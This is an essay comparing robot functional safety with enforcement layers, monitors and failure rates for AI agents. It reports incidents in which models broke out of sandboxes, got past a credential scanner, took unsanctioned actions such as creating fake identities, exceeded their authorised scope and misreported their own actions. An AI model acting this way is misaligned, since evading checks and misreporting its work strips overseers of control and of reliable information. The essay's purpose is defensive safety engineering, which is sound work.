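False alarms matter more when stopping is harmful. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on its Astra model may mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop long-running tasks. Stopping a robot needlessly delays production, but stopping an agent in the middle of a migration could lose data. A designer who has not provided a state in which the agent can safely stop will therefore be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

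### One checkpoint

An arm can move only if power reaches its motors, and it can't add motors, so a switch in the power supply can stop every movement, including ones nobody foresaw. A software agent may have dozens of tools, and if one of them runs code, the agent can write more tools.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that agents which modify themselves create and reuse unsafe tools. In its experiments, the prompts required the agents to preserve authorisation, and nobody had poisoned their memory or given them hostile instructions. Invalid reuse could still arise when the agents optimised their work or when a dependency became known later. The process that selected which versions to keep then determined whether the fault stayed active.

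A list of approved tools won't include the new ones an agent writes, but every new tool still has to run on a computer and use its files or network. The checkpoint therefore belongs underneath the tools. For example, if a payment service accepts only requests signed with a secret key that the enforcement layer holds, every payment tool the agent writes has to go through that layer. Model output is another possible checkpoint, because an agent needs it for every new decision, much as a robot arm needs power. Control Room uses this checkpoint, although it can only halt a job and can't distinguish a good action from a bad one.

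These checkpoints fail more often than motor switches do. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that models have escaped from sandboxes during internal tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Outside a single company's systems, even model output does not come from a single source. A robot maker wants a single point where power can be cut, but Stan notes that large models run across data centres designed to avoid single points of failure, and that the developer may not control all of them.

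### A planner that does not search for gaps

A task program that commands too high a speed will do so on every cycle until a programmer changes it. It never switches to a route where the speed limit doesn't apply. An agent that is refused may try something else, and several incidents in 2026 show that agents do this even when no attacker is involved.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During an internal test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, while the test's public instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model followed the public instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posting to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another test, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential to reach other systems' private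 solutions. The model found a way past the scanner and wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to do so. OpenAI paused internal access until it had built new safeguards.

Axios reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in cybersecurity tests, where it documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests ask a model to attack something, so the count doesn't indicate how often an office agent would overstep, but the actions do show that a model allowed to attack one target may go beyond that target.

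In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave two reasons, reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead without asking for permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. An enforcement layer that relied on such a model's own account of its actions would sometimes act on false information.

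Training can also reduce the problem. In a safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. GPT-6.1 then did worse than its predecessor, so improvement in one version does not guarantee that the next will be as good.

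Fixed limits can still work against a capable agent that searches for gaps, because searching only finds gaps that exist. If the payment service refuses everything above €10,000 in total, and the agent has no other way to spend, searching will not help it exceed that amount. But searching does undermine a failure rate based on chance. If a check misses one command in a million, a program that fails at random gets through about once in a million attempts, while an agent that studies the check may need far fewer.

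Robot safety measures already have to account for people who deliberately bypass them. A worker who disables a gate switch because a proper shutdown takes five minutes is a better comparison for a persistent agent than the task program is. The robot standards aim to reduce the motive for bypassing, and an agent designer can do the same by giving a blocked agent an approved way to request access and by not setting goals that it can reach only by breaking a rule. This should reduce the number of attempts, but unlike the payment service's refusal, it can't guarantee that none succeed.

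### Harmless actions that add up

A hand recovers from a light bump, so the integrator can usually judge each contact separately. One exception is when two arms press the same hand against the bench with 140 newtons each. Together they exert 280 newtons, but neither safety controller detects a violation. The integrator has to assess the whole cell to find this problem.

Agents' actions can often be harmful in combination even when each one is permitted. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer list, write a file and send a file, but together these steps can leak the list. OpenAI learned this from the scanner incident, in which each step could look acceptable although nobody would have approved the outcome. Its new monitor reviews everything the model has done so far and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set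 of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before.

OpenAI rated all the misses low severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on that machine, and it did no damage because it timed out. A robot inspector would probably not classify a failure by its result when that result was due to luck.

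An agent can cause harm that no one intended. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeat failed actions, misread the results of their tools and eventually cross a boundary after a harmless request. Small deviations compound because each step builds on the text of earlier ones. If every step carried an independent 0.1 percent chance of an uncorrected error, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps would be about 63 percent. The paper also cites controlled experiments in which models broke rules when they had tools but followed the same rules when they had only text.

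Checks on individual agents don't cover every way that agents can interact. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* how one agent's messages can lead another to false conclusions even when no message is openly malicious. They suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person, and call this the most important extension of their design.

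The remedy is simpler for countable quantities such as money, because the payment service can keep one total for all the agents. Leaks and false beliefs can't be totalled this way, so detecting them requires judging the whole sequence, usually with another model that can itself be wrong.

### Measured limits and a stated failure rate

The contact limits for robots have weaknesses, such as the doubtful pressure values for soft tissue. Researchers could find these weaknesses because volunteers can feel the force and pressure of contact and instruments can measure them. An agent's limits, by contrast, usually come from a manager's estimate of what seems reasonable.

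An equivalent of the pain studies would relate the size of an action to the harm it causes. For spending, a company can work out from its accounts how much it could lose without serious trouble. For reach, researchers could collect cases in which an agent sent a wrong message and fit a curve relating the number of people who received it to the cost of putting it right. Insurers, who paid for much of the research on robot injuries, would have an interest in such data. None of the proposals below derives a limit this way. They address the failure rate, which is the other half of the problem.

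Bensalem and colleagues come closest to the robot approach. They propose three separately certified layers, which they illustrate with a care robot that takes its instructions in ordinary language. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and rules before it acts. The operational layer checks whether current conditions, such as lighting and access to rooms, are among those it is certified for. The functional layer monitors the execution. If the layers hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then

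P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

In the worst case, the layers' failure probabilities add up. If each of the three layers fails in one task out of 1,000, as many as three tasks in 1,000 may be unsafe. This upper limit holds even if the layers do not fail independently.

Nobody can yet supply the probabilities for an agent based on a language model. Bensalem and colleagues explain that an agent's steps are not independent trials, because each step depends on the ones before, and that the same instruction can produce different plans. Testers have to measure everything again when the model changes. Bensalem and colleagues also cite a proposal for "behavioral contracts", which would state that a rule holds with probability at least p over k steps, at a given level of confidence. These contracts are probably the nearest counterpart to a PFH so far. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy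 Large Language Models* (2026) offers simpler figures as evidence for a functional-safety analysis, such as the rate of unsafe actions and how reliably a person can interrupt the agent.

The amount of testing required is a further obstacle. Suppose testers ran 54,000 independent tasks, as many as in OpenAI's simulation, and found no violations. They could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that violations occur in fewer than about one task in 18,000. If each task took an hour, that rate would correspond to PL a, the lowest grade. Demonstrating PL d would take 3 million hours, the same as for a network that detects people, and testers would have to start again with each new model.

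However, robot makers state a PFH only for the safety controller, not for the task program. Developers could build an enforcement layer in ordinary code under the same kind of software development rules as that controller, and could publish its response time and how often it fails to answer, even if the model behind it has no rating. This works only for limits that code can check. If the layer relies on a second model's judgement, it includes a component whose failure probability is unknown.

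Developers also have no standard to certify such a layer against. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents, tried to compare its criteria with other documents. It found no published requirements from the agent standards initiative at NIST, the US standards agency, and no text from two IEEE projects on agents.

### Arguments over borrowing functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with whether protective functions work when needed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) considers safety and reliability engineering particularly relevant to general-purpose AI, citing its long use in flight control and nuclear reactors. It stresses that accidents can have more complex causes than a failed component. This applies to agents, because an agent can do harm even when each of its parts works as designed.

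McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) are more cautious in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Traditional safety engineering, which they call "downstream", assesses a system in a particular use, such as a vehicle on certain roads at certain speeds. "Upstream" work on the most capable AI models covers dangers that don't depend on how the model is used, such as its ability to evade human control. They think exchange between the two fields is promising, and ask whether the idea of common-mode failure could help assess guardrails.

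A single attack could probably get past two guardrails that run on the same model, because both may miss it, just as one fault can disable both channels of a safety controller. Using two different models helps less than it seems to, because leading models share much of their training data, as Bensalem and colleagues point out.

The split between upstream model developers and downstream firms also resembles the one in ISO 10218, where Part 1 covers robot manufacturers and Part 2 covers integrators. A model developer, like a robot manufacturer, supplies an incomplete product. The firm that gives the model tools and data does the integrator's work, and is responsible for limits on tools and spending. But a robot arm has no upstream dangers comparable to a model evading control, so Part 1 offers model developers little guidance on such dangers.

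*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because the definition excludes some projects that belong to the field on a broader view. The paper distinguishes that definition from the weaker claim that AI developers should apply lessons from safety engineering, and the comparison with robots needs only the weaker claim.

AI safety work already borrows some methods from other industries. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument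 from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Robot manufacturers have an easier task because the next model of an arm will still be a chain of joints with motors and brakes.
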